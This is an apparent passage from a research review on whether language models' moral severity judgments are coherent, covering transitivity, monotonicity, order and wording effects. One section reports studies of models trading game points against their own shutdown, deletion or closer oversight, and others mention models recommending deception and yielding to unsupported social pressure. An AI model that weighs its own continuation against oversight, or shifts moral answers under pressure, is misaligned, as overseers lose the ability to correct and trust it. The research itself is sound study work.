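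Wasson and colleagues argue that if a language model's choices fit no ranking, the model can't have made them by picking the worse violation each time. This assumes that "worse than" is transitive. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that we can't take this for granted. According to *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, Temkin holds that moral intuitions are often intransitive, so we must give up either transitivity or some strongly held intuitions.

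Temkin's best-known cases involve a long series of small steps. Suppose one person will be tortured for two years. It seems worse if a hundred people suffer slightly milder torture for almost as long, and worse again if ten thousand people suffer something slightly milder than that. After enough steps, the outcome is a vast number of people with one mild headache each. Every step seemed to make things worse, yet most people would say the torture is worse than the headaches, so the judgments form a cycle. Temkin thinks each of these judgments may be reasonable, because what matters in a comparison can depend on the outcomes being compared. For example, the number of victims matters a great deal when comparing two similar agonies, even though no number of mild headaches adds up to the torture.

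Alex Voorhoeve, Arnaldur Stefánsson and Brian Wallace attribute such judgments to a similarity heuristic. When two harms look about equally bad, people ignore the small difference in severity and compare the numbers of victims, which look very different. Ignoring one such difference causes little error, but over many steps the ignored differences add up to the full difference between torture and a headache. On this view, the step-by-step judgments are the unreliable ones, so the cycle is no reason to doubt that badness is transitive. The explanation is plausible but not decisive, because a defender of Temkin could accept that people reason this way and still insist that the number of victims is what matters when harms are similar.

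Hanson replies that moral intuitions are noisy enough to produce about as many cycles as we see, even if moral truth is perfectly transitive, but he cites no study for that rate. Noise also seems a poor explanation of Temkin's cases, because random errors should produce cycles in both directions, but in these cases people's judgments predictably cycle in one direction.

There is also a practical argument for transitivity, called the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each of three trades and end up with what they started with, minus the money. The argument applies to an AI system that acts on its preferences, but it has less force against intransitive severity judgments alone, since a model can judge one harm worse than another without trading anything.

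If Temkin is right, a cycle in a list that trades severity against the number of victims might not be an error, and researchers who build such a list should expect cycles from thoughtful people too. His argument gives less support to the language models' judgments in the moral foundations experiment, because the seven acts in a block don't form a series of small steps. One could still try to defend the cycle through the interrupted speech, the insult and the general's remark by saying that a different consideration matters in each pair. That defence doesn't work for Grok's reversed ranking, because each pair contained the same two acts both times.

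## Monotonicity: whether a greater harm is ranked as worse

A language model's severity judgments are monotonic if, when a harm gets worse and nothing else changes, the model picks it as the worse option at least as often as before. For example, a model that judges a broken leg worse than a leak of medical records should also judge an amputation worse than the same leak. A model can rank a list of harms consistently and still violate monotonicity when one of them becomes slightly more severe. Most of the evidence concerns preferences between many kinds of outcomes, so it bears on severity judgments only indirectly.

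### Fitted utilities and rare cycles

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) began the debate with *Utility Engineering*, which concluded that language models have coherent preferences and that larger models have more coherent ones. They gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked which the model would prefer. They showed each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. They then fitted Thurstone's model to the pooled answers, which gives each outcome an average position on a scale and its own spread around that average. They call the average the outcome's utility. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them, favouring pairs whose estimated utilities were close.

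In models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately. These models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers tested for cycles by drawing three outcomes at random. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers.

But most triads from such a long and varied list are easy to rank. Anyone with a rough sense of good and bad can rank a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike.

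Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a similar trend in 20 models that had to perform the task they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some of the weaker models strongly favoured the option in one position, which creates cycles by itself. Without the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for questions. For a set of work tasks it was −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues reply that the preferences are incoherent whatever causes the cycles. That is a fair description of behaviour, but it leaves open whether the more capable models have more definite rankings or just less position bias.

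Mazeika and colleagues also varied quantities, such as the number of lives saved in a country. GPT-4o's utilities closely followed a logarithmic curve, so saving more lives generally had higher utility. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a good example of a coherent but objectionable preference. The curves are only indirect evidence of monotonicity, because each utility combines many comparisons and the researchers dropped any series that fitted the curve badly.

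### Making one option worse

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting utilities to a fixed list is too easy, and that coherent values should extend to new cases. Suppose a model judges harm A worse than harm B, and judges A+, a more severe version of A, worse than A. If it also judges B worse than A+, its answers form a cycle.

For choice probabilities, the requirement is

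P(A+ over B) ≥ P(A over B)

The general random utility model almost implies this. Its triangle inequality, applied to these three harms, is

P(A+ over A) + P(A over B) − P(A+ over B) ≤ 1

If the model always judges A+ worse than A, the first term is 1, so P(A+ over B) can't be lower than P(A over B). If it judges A+ worse 98% of the time, the inequality allows P(A+ over B) to be up to two percentage points lower. The weak utility model is less strict and rules out only a drop from above 50% to below it.

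Suppose an AI system switches off a factory's safety alarm and a worker suffers one of seven leg injuries. We compare each injury with the same harm, a leak of 200 people's medical records. The table shows how often four invented models judge the injury worse than the leak.

| Injury | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Cut that needs stitches | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
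| Broken leg | 35% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Broken leg and a permanent limp | 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Loss of the leg below the knee | 80% | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Loss of the whole leg | 90% | 0% | 79% | 90% |
| Loss of both legs | 97% | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| Monotone? | yes | yes | no | no |

Model 2 passes even though it judges the leak worse than the loss of both legs, which most people would think badly wrong. Model 3 fails because of a single percentage point, though its majority choices still fit a ranking. Model 4 has a real cycle, since it judges the limp worse than the leak and the leak worse than losing the lower leg. Such a reversal is easier to locate with seven steps than with the three tiers some researchers use to try to predict action from graded harms.

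### One hundred value ladders

Ajayi and colleagues built ladders like this one from the outcomes in the utility engineering study. They left out outcomes with no feature that could be ordered, such as sports results, and outcomes that differed only in quantity, such as sums of money. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a feature that made it more or less desirable, then wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of the original sentence. MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from the same group, includes a ladder of ten-minute experiences that rises from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of a person's life.

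The researchers had GPT-5.5 check the 146 resulting ladders. To keep a ladder, they required the model to prefer the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and to put all seven steps in the intended order when they were shuffled. The model also judged whether each step changed only the intended feature. This last check was lenient, since only nine ladders passed it outright and the researchers let through another 115 with inconclusive results. After all three checks, 100 ladders remained.

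The 100 ladders cover many kinds of outcome, including American politics (29 ladders), personal finances (15), human well-being (11) and religion (1). Some vary something bad, such as the depth of a recession, with the mildest outcome on the top step. The published results don't report these ladders separately, and the model was always asked which outcome it would prefer, so the experiment gives no figure for severity judgments.

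In the main experiment, the researchers compared each of a ladder's seven steps with the same 30 statements. The models answered every question 20 times, ten in each order. This gave a curve of seven choice probabilities for each ladder and comparison statement, or 3,000 curves per model. The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. A curve is strictly monotone if it never falls from one step to the next.

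When the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they preferred the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. This rate is partly a result of how the ladders were selected, because the researchers had discarded those on which GPT-5.5 disagreed with the intended order. The models followed the order less consistently when they compared the steps with the comparison statements instead. Only 59.5% of the resulting curves were strictly monotone, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%.

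Whether a pass rate of 59.5% is low depends on the comparison. Seven different numbers in random order would increase at every step only once in 5,040 times. If each of the six steps in a ladder had the same independent chance of a fall, a 59.5% pass rate would mean a fall on about one step in twelve.

One example in MINT Lab's slides suggests that wording may cause some of the falls. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model, chose between ten minutes of human happiness and saving an alligator from death. Its preference for the happiness fell twice, from the third step to the fourth and again at the top. The third step describes mild happiness at some length, while the fourth is just the original sentence, "A human is happy for ten minutes." On every ladder, the middle step keeps the original wording and Claude wrote the other six, so a fall at the middle step could reflect a change of style. Rewriting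 the middle steps in Claude's style would test this.

Monotonicity also varied by subject. With reasoning off, the average was 68% for ladders about life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. With reasoning on, the averages were 89%, 43% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, so the models must have absorbed real disagreements about religion and freedom from their training data. This is possible, but noise changes more judgments when two options are close, and some subjects may contain more close choices. The averages also cover only four ladders for life and species, three for personal freedom and one for religion.

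### Flat curves, small dips and repeated answers

A flat curve never falls, so it counts as strictly monotone. A model that always answered "A" would therefore get a perfect score, with every step at 50%. Direct comparisons of steps would reveal the problem, because the model would get only half of them right.

Flat curves can also be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. If someone thinks that a death is worse than any damage to property, the curve for a ladder of property damage will be flat at 0% when each step is compared with a death. That curve is coherent, but it doesn't show whether the person distinguishes minor damage from major damage.

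Ajayi and colleagues also ran the Jonckheere–Terpstra trend test, which checks whether a model's choices tend to rise along the ladder even if there are dips. On average, 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict monotonicity, 80.1%, but the lowest share of curves with a trend, 58.0%, so at least 22% of its curves passed the strict test without a detectable rise. Across the 16 configurations, the two measures correlate at about −0.54, so a model's place in the published ranking partly reflects how many flat curves it had.

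A small dip can make a curve fail the strict monotonicity test even if it rises overall. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had a significant upward trend on 86.1% of its curves, but only 25.3% were strictly monotone, so at least 60.8% rose overall but failed the test. Some dips could be sampling error if the 20 answers at each step were independent. If a perfectly monotone model's choice probability rose from 35% to 65% in steps of five points, then with 20 independent answers per step, neighbouring steps would appear in the wrong order about a third of the time, and fewer than one curve in ten would pass.

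However, the answers were not independent, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0. At that setting the software always picks the most probable token, so asking the same question ten times in the same order should produce nearly the same answer each time, although small numerical differences between runs can occasionally change it, especially after long reasoning. In practice, 20 answers contain little more information than two, one for each order. Most choice probabilities should therefore be close to 0%, 50% or 100%, and a typical fall probably reflects a changed answer in at least one order rather than a drop of one or two points.

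Repetition also makes the trend test overconfident. Suppose a model never prefers the first six steps to the comparison statement and prefers the seventh in only one order. If each order supplies one real answer, the single exception among 14 answers had a one-in-seven chance of landing on the top step. If the test counts 140 independent answers instead, the same pattern would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. The 77.2% therefore overstates the evidence for upward trends. The same overconfidence makes the missing trends in Opus's curves harder to dismiss. The test would usually have detected even a changed answer in one order, so those curves must have been almost completely flat.

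The lowest score, 10.1%, has a different problem. It belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, which has had pretraining but no post-training, and the researchers calculated its choice probabilities from token probabilities. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip makes a curve fail, whereas repeated answers at temperature 0 tie very often. Because the measurement changed along with the model, this result is not the strong support that MINT Lab's slides claim for the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas from which post-training selects.

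The experiment shows that some models' answers change from one step of a ladder to the next, but not in order of severity. GPT-5.4 Nano is the clearest case. But 59.5% isn't a reliable estimate of how coherent models are, because flat curves raise the figure and trivial dips lower it. It would help to know how many curves were flat and how many dips crossed 50%.

### Reasoning and scale

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning.

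| Language model | Strictly monotone, reasoning off | Strictly monotone, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
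| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Strict monotonicity rose with reasoning in five of the six models, by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family, and fell by almost nine points in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The share of curves with an upward trend fell in all six, so some of the gain may come from curves that became flat. If the net loss of upward trends came entirely from curves that also went from failing the monotonicity test to passing it, those curves would account for about 9 of Nano's 33 points, 12 of Mini's 20 and 11 of the full-size model's 17, and could account for the whole gain in Opus and Nemotron. Reasoning probably does help Nano, but this is much less clear for the others.

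Model size had no consistent effect on strict monotonicity. Mini scored higher than both the smaller Nano and the full-size GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they don't test this.

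These results don't refute Mazeika and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things. When the GPT-5.4 models compared the steps of a ladder directly, their accuracy without reasoning did rise with size, from 95.8% to 98.4% to 99.0%. That task is closer to the original study's comparisons of outcomes. Larger models may well have fewer cycles among outcomes in general while improving little on close comparisons with an outside alternative. Three sizes of one model are also too few to establish how coherence depends on scale, particularly when flat curves raise the score.

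### Harms that may not be comparable

A forced choice is based on the assumption that one option is worse or that the two are equally bad. Some philosophers think options can also be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong.

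*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes the same attitude with two options, A and B, and slightly better versions of each, A+ and B+. Someone may prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, but have no preference between A and B, even when only one of them is replaced by its better version.

A person may be unable to say whether it is worse to expose someone's affair or to cost them $20,000. Raising the loss to $21,000 makes it a greater harm, but probably doesn't settle the comparison. If a language model were in the same position and had to answer anyway, a trivial difference in wording might lead it to rank the $20,000 loss as worse than the exposure, and the exposure as worse than the $21,000 loss. Together with the answer that losing $21,000 is worse than losing $20,000, these two answers would form a cycle, although neither would reflect a judgment about severity.

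Ajayi and colleagues observe that models nearly always committed firmly to one option. At temperature 0, however, this is not evidence of a firm preference, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 51% and the other 49% will choose the first every time.

Token probabilities are more informative. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains that an indifferent model with no position bias should give each option half of the probability. An even split could mean either that the harms are equally bad or that they are incommensurable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses the small improvement test to distinguish these cases, and a ladder of harms suits this test well. Suppose two harms are tied and the steps of the ladder are half a unit apart on a Bradley–Terry scale. Making one harm worse, one step at a time, should move the choice probability from 50%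 to 62%, then 73%, then 82%. If the probability stays near 50% over several steps that the model can easily put in order, incommensurability is a better explanation than equality. Researchers could also let the model answer that neither harm is worse.

Incommensurability would not make the models' answers easier to rely on. Ajayi and colleagues care about coherence because trusting an agent requires some ability to predict its choices in one case from its choices in another, and arbitrary picks are hard to predict whatever their cause. But incommensurability does weaken the inference from a cycle to contradictory values, and an experiment that only allows "A" or "B" can't distinguish incommensurable harms from contradictory values.

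### Penalties that grow step by step

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) varied the intensity of a penalty to the language model itself. The model's goal was to maximise its points in a game where it picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Picking 3 carried a penalty rated from 0 to 10, such as a period of shutdown, closer human oversight or a chance that its weights would be deleted. One of the six categories instead offered free time as a reward for picking 2. The researchers tested eight models, giving 48 combinations of model and category, and collected 50 answers at each of the 11 intensities.

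Only five of the 48 combinations (10%) showed meaningful coherence. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked 3 less and less often as restrictions on its capabilities increased. In the other four, the model switched abruptly at some threshold. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 until the chance of deletion reached about 50%, while Claude Opus 4.1 stopped as soon as there was any chance of deletion. Another 17 combinations had a statistically significant but uneven response, which the researchers classed as weak, and 26 had no detectable trade-off.

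Flat curves pass the test of strict monotonicity but do not count as coherent under these categories. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the model's choices did not change between intensity 0 and intensity 10. All 14 would pass the strict test, as would the five coherent combinations, for a total of at least 19 of 48, or 40%. The same answers can therefore yield a coherence rate of 10% or 40%, depending on whether indifference to the penalty counts as coherent. A model that always picks 3 is following the instructions, so its flat curve is hardly a sign of incoherence.

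The 17 weak responses are more troubling, because the choices changed with the penalty, sometimes by a lot, but not steadily. GPT-4o's choices varied by 90 percentage points across the levels of capability restriction, and the researchers classed the response as weak only because the curve was irregular. With 50 answers per level, a proportion near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so some of the smaller reversals may be noise. The prompt was also faulty in the category that produced the one gradual response, because it described the penalty as a capability restriction but defined its scale by the length of a shutdown.

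## Order, wording and format: whether irrelevant changes alter the ranking

A severity judgment is invariant if it stays the same when the question changes in ways unrelated to the harms. A model that judges a blackmail threat worse than a leak of company documents should do so whichever is listed first, and whether the options are labeled A and B or 1 and 2. If asked which is less bad, the model should pick the leak.

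A useful test of whether a change is irrelevant is whether someone who had read only one version of the question could write the other without learning anything new. Anyone can swap two options, relabel them or turn "worse" into "less bad", so none of these changes should affect the ranking. But someone told only that "a worker broke his leg" couldn't know whether a colleague pushed him or merely failed to warn him. Those two versions contain different facts, and many moral theories allow such facts to matter. Changing who is asking also fails the test, even though the harm stays the same, because a nurse and an insurance lawyer may mean different things when they ask how bad a broken leg is.

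The judgments are incoherent if the ranking moves after a change that passes the test for irrelevance. If the change fails that test, the model may have responded to something that matters, and we need a moral argument to decide whether it should have.

### Framing and contrast in people

The best-known framing effect in people comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group saw the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. The change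 of wording is irrelevant because 400 people die if 200 of the 600 are saved. Some psychologists have objected that people interpret "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two versions different.

Allen Parducci reported in 1968 that students judged the same misdeeds more leniently when the list also contained much worse ones. This contrast effect is a particular problem for ratings of single harms, because a rating of 6 out of 10 depends on what else the person has just read. Pairwise comparisons are less affected. If a massacre earlier in the list makes a burglary and a fraud seem milder by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. Researchers usually avoid the problem with language models by asking each question in a fresh conversation.

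### How a position bias creates a cycle

Suppose a model's severity scale puts harm A at 0.2, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and whichever harm the question lists first gets a bonus of 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds that the model picks the first harm as worse are the first harm's severity minus the second's, plus 0.5. A researcher who asks about each pair once, in the orders A–B, B–C and C–A, will find log-odds of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, or probabilities of 65%, 65% and 57%. The model favors the first harm each time, so its judgments form a cycle (A worse than B, B worse than C, C worse than A) even though its severity scale ranks the three harms consistently.

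Asking about each pair in both orders solves the problem.

| Comparison | Log-odds when listed in this order | Log-odds when listed in reverse | Average | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B over C | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C over A | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The bonus adds to the gap between two harms in one order and subtracts from it in the other, so averaging the two orders cancels the bonus and gives the true gaps exactly.

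Many researchers average the probabilities instead of the log-odds. If the bonus for being listed first is constant, this keeps the ranking but makes the gaps look smaller. The effect is tiny here (52.3% for A over B instead of 52.5%), but with a gap of 1 and a bonus of 3, the average would be 55% instead of 73%. Taking only the model's most probable answer is worse, because the bonus of 0.5 is larger than any of the gaps. The model would choose the harm listed first every time, so every pair would look like a tie.

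The correction also assumes that the bonus is the same whichever harm comes first. If a vividly described harm gains 0.5 from being first and a drily described one gains only 0.1, averaging over the two orders leaves the vivid harm 0.2 too high relative to the dry one. Researchers can't distinguish this error from a real difference in severity using the answers alone, and would have to rewrite the descriptions to detect it.

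### Labels, order and reversed questions

A model may favour an option's label as well as its position. If option A always comes first, swapping the harms between A and B can't separate the two biases, so the researcher also has to list B before A in some questions.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-tested a study by Takemoto that used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a runaway car. Takemoto had found that language models share some human priorities, such as saving people rather than pets. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all its apparent priorities reversed.

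A model that always picks (B) shouldn't appear to have any priorities, so Oh and Demberg checked how the earlier study had generated its dilemmas. When the two outcomes differed in the number of people saved, Case 1 saved the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that tended to pick the first option would therefore seem to prefer saving more people, and one that tended to pick the second would seem to prefer saving fewer.

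They then balanced the dilemmas and tested four open models on small changes to the prompt. The table shows how often these changes altered the answer. A model that guessed at random would change half its answers.

| Change to the question | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped, outcomes left in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Outcomes swapped, labels left in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
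| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |

Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 versions of the prompt for 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the other three models did so for about 1% or fewer. Some answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same, because the researchers sampled with some randomness, which can change a model's answer when the choice is close.

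If the table counts changes in the outcome chosen, Mistral's results look more like a preference for a position than a preference for a label, as Oh and Demberg interpret them. A model that always chose "Case 1" would have switched outcomes under both kinds of swap, but Mistral switched almost only when the outcomes traded places, as would a model that always chose whichever came first.

These models are old, but newer ones also show order effects. In Wasson and colleagues' tests of five 2025 models, reversing the order altered most of the moral rankings. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had models choose between responses to 5,144 dilemmas and found a statistically significant position bias in all 18 model configurations with enough usable answers. The biases were modest, with each configuration choosing option A between 39% and 66% of the time overall. But a model that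 favours the first option on some pairs and the second on others would choose option A about 50% of the time, so these figures may understate how many answers depended on order.

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how often ten models kept their answer when two options traded places, and how often they correctly reversed it when the question asked for the opposite. The models judged which summary was more coherent, which document was more relevant and which event came first, none of which is a moral question. On the summaries, each model kept between 53% and 78% of its answers after the swap and correctly reversed between 49% and 85%. Results were generally better for the order of events, where the questions have more objective answers. Mistral 7B was almost perfectly transitive on the summaries, with no cycle in 95% of sets of five, but it kept only 60% of its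 answers after a swap and correctly reversed only 51%. Asking the models to reason first didn't reliably help.

Reversing the question can also remove position bias, without changing the order of the options. In the example above, with A listed first, the log-odds of picking A as worse are 0.6. The log-odds of picking A as less bad are −0.1 + 0.5, or 0.4. Half the difference between the two is 0.1, the true gap, and half their sum is 0.5, the bonus for being listed first. This works only if the model treats "worse" and "less bad" as exact opposites, and the results from Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not.

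A bias of fixed size is most likely to change a ranking when the options are close. In the example, a bonus of 0.5 can't reverse any pair more than 0.5 apart. Consistent with this, Oh and Demberg found that the models were accurate across prompts when the scenario wasn't a dilemma. Close choices may also explain a finding in *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant giving something up, such as whether to correct a manager who has praised you for a teammate's work. Rewording the dilemma or reordering the options flipped recommendations to deceive much more often than recommendations to be honest. They think this is because deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of a model's internal representations. But the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, so the deceptive recommendations may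 instead have come from closer choices.

An order effect is a serious objection to a fitted ranking if it reverses pairs of harms that should be far apart in severity, but only a mild one if it just breaks ties.

### Answering yes or no

Some researchers ask for a yes or no instead of a choice between two options. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5) moral dilemmas with the question worded in opposite ways, such as a person asking whether they were wrong to do something or wrong not to do it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the change in wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models leaned towards "no"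 whichever way the question was worded. Cheung and her colleagues suspect that post-training causes or strengthens this bias.

A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may be responding to the word "no", to its position on the page, or to the idea of rejecting a proposal. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these explanations by putting 1.35 million questions about twenty dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Half the questions asked about approval and half about opposition. The order of "yes" and "no" also varied, and another set of questions replaced the two words with neutral labels.

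With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". The word accounted for 70 points and its position for 21. With neutral labels, the model had no detectable tendency to accept or reject proposals. GPT-5.6 Luna, also with reasoning off, had a yes–no gap of only 8 points, which could be chance, but with neutral labels it was 42 points more likely to endorse a course of action when that meant accepting the proposal put to it. A bias against the word "yes" probably hid this tendency in the yes–no format. A researcher who only swapped "approve" and "oppose" would have rated Luna among the most consistent models.

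Reasoning reduced the largest gaps. It cut Sonnet 4.5's by 70 points and Luna's preference for accepting proposals from 42 points to 22. Huang also found that the biases almost vanished on dilemmas where a model had a firm view. Only 18 dilemmas entered the main analysis, so the figures for individual models are less certain than one might expect from 1.35 million answers.

A model that tends to agree with whatever a question proposes may answer yes to both "Is A worse than B?" and "Is B worse than A?" Asking which of the two harms is worse avoids this source of bias because the question doesn't propose an answer.

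### Acting and doing nothing

Omission bias is a tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by failing to act. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. PsyPost reports that the models' bias was also strong on dilemmas closer to everyday life, where people showed none.

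In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, and the model must say whether you will give it. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless you stop him, and the model must say whether you will stop him. Answering no to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second. Across eight models, the share of pairs answered no both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B.

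Gemini's low score is misleading because it also answered yes to both questions on 23% of the pairs. It favoured the same outcome in both versions 71% of the time, compared with 84% for Llama 3.1 70B. Gemma 3 12B did so 44% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random answers. The larger model was more consistent in all three families that the researchers tested at two sizes. The researchers deliberately chose difficult scenarios, keeping only those on which model-generated advocates of different moral theories disagreed. On these, the models answered no to both questions about 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% on scenarios drawn at random from the full collection.

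Someone who thinks interfering requires a strong reason could answer "no" to both versions of the deer story without contradiction. By the test at the start of this section, the two versions contain different facts, since in one you would be setting a killing in motion and in the other you would be overruling a friend. The scoring can't distinguish this reluctance to interfere from a habit of saying "no", because "no" always means doing nothing. Replacing yes and no with neutral options, such as "tell him to go ahead" and "say nothing", would make the test more informative.

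It seems best to include only actions or only omissions in a list of harms, and to mix them only in a separate experiment. If a list includes both blackmail and failure to report blackmail, the ranking will reflect both the severity of the harms and how the model judges omissions.

### Context that may matter

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details to dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule to achieve some good. In one, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Some details spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, some described suffering vividly, and others turned a stranger into a relative. The researchers tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas and collected 60 answers to each version across two orders and three question formats, so order effects should largely cancel.

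Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were initially strict about rules shifted about as much as the others. In a survey, 132 people shifted by similar amounts. Turning the stranger into a relative moved them most (12 points), followed by describing the suffering vividly (11) and stating the benefit explicitly (8), but the models on average responded most to the explicit benefit and least to the relative.

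These shifts are poor evidence of incoherence because most of the details are relevant. Terrified screams indicate how much someone is suffering, and many people think they owe more to their children than to strangers. A model that ignored every such detail would be perfectly stable but possibly worse at moral judgment. Stating the benefit explicitly is a better candidate for a framing effect, since it often repeats what the dilemma already implies.

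The researchers also asked whether the models shifted on the same dilemmas as people. Most of the correlations were positive but weak. With only 20 dilemmas in the survey, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero. The researchers give 18 correlations for the best-matched model from each of six providers, and only three reach that level.

### Social pressure

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models on factual and moral questions with two options each. They added claims that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any reason for it, and collected 972,000 answers under this pressure.

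On factual questions, strong pressure towards the correct answer changed 40% of the wrong answers, while strong pressure towards the wrong answer changed 32% of the correct ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can to some extent tell good advice from bad on factual questions, but not at all on moral ones.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because before any pressure the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is chance level. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, pressure towards the benchmark's answers is no different for the model from pressure away from them, so the two rates should be about equal. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, so the questions or their format may be at fault.

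Unsupported claims often changed moral answers, but the rate varied widely between models. Pressure away from the benchmark's answer changed 10% of the relevant answers from Llama 3.1 70B, 13% from GPT-4o and 68% from GPT-4o-mini. Uncertainty can't fully explain these changes, because even when the first answer had a probability above 90%, misleading pressure changed 41% of moral answers, compared with 19% of factual ones.

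An expert's opinion is new information, so it isn't strictly an irrelevant change. Deferring to experts is often sensible when the severity of a harm depends on technical facts, such as how quickly a poison acts. But if a model picks whichever harm experts are said to consider worse, its answer depends mostly on the claimed endorsement. Researchers can measure this the way they measure position bias, by asking each question twice, with the endorsement on a different side each time. Half the difference in log-odds between the two versions is the size of the endorsement's effect, and the average is the model's judgment without it.

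### Ratings, choices and free text

Researchers can ask a model to rate each harm separately, pick the more severe of two harms, or describe the severity of harms in its own words. If the model has a single ranking, all three methods should produce it.

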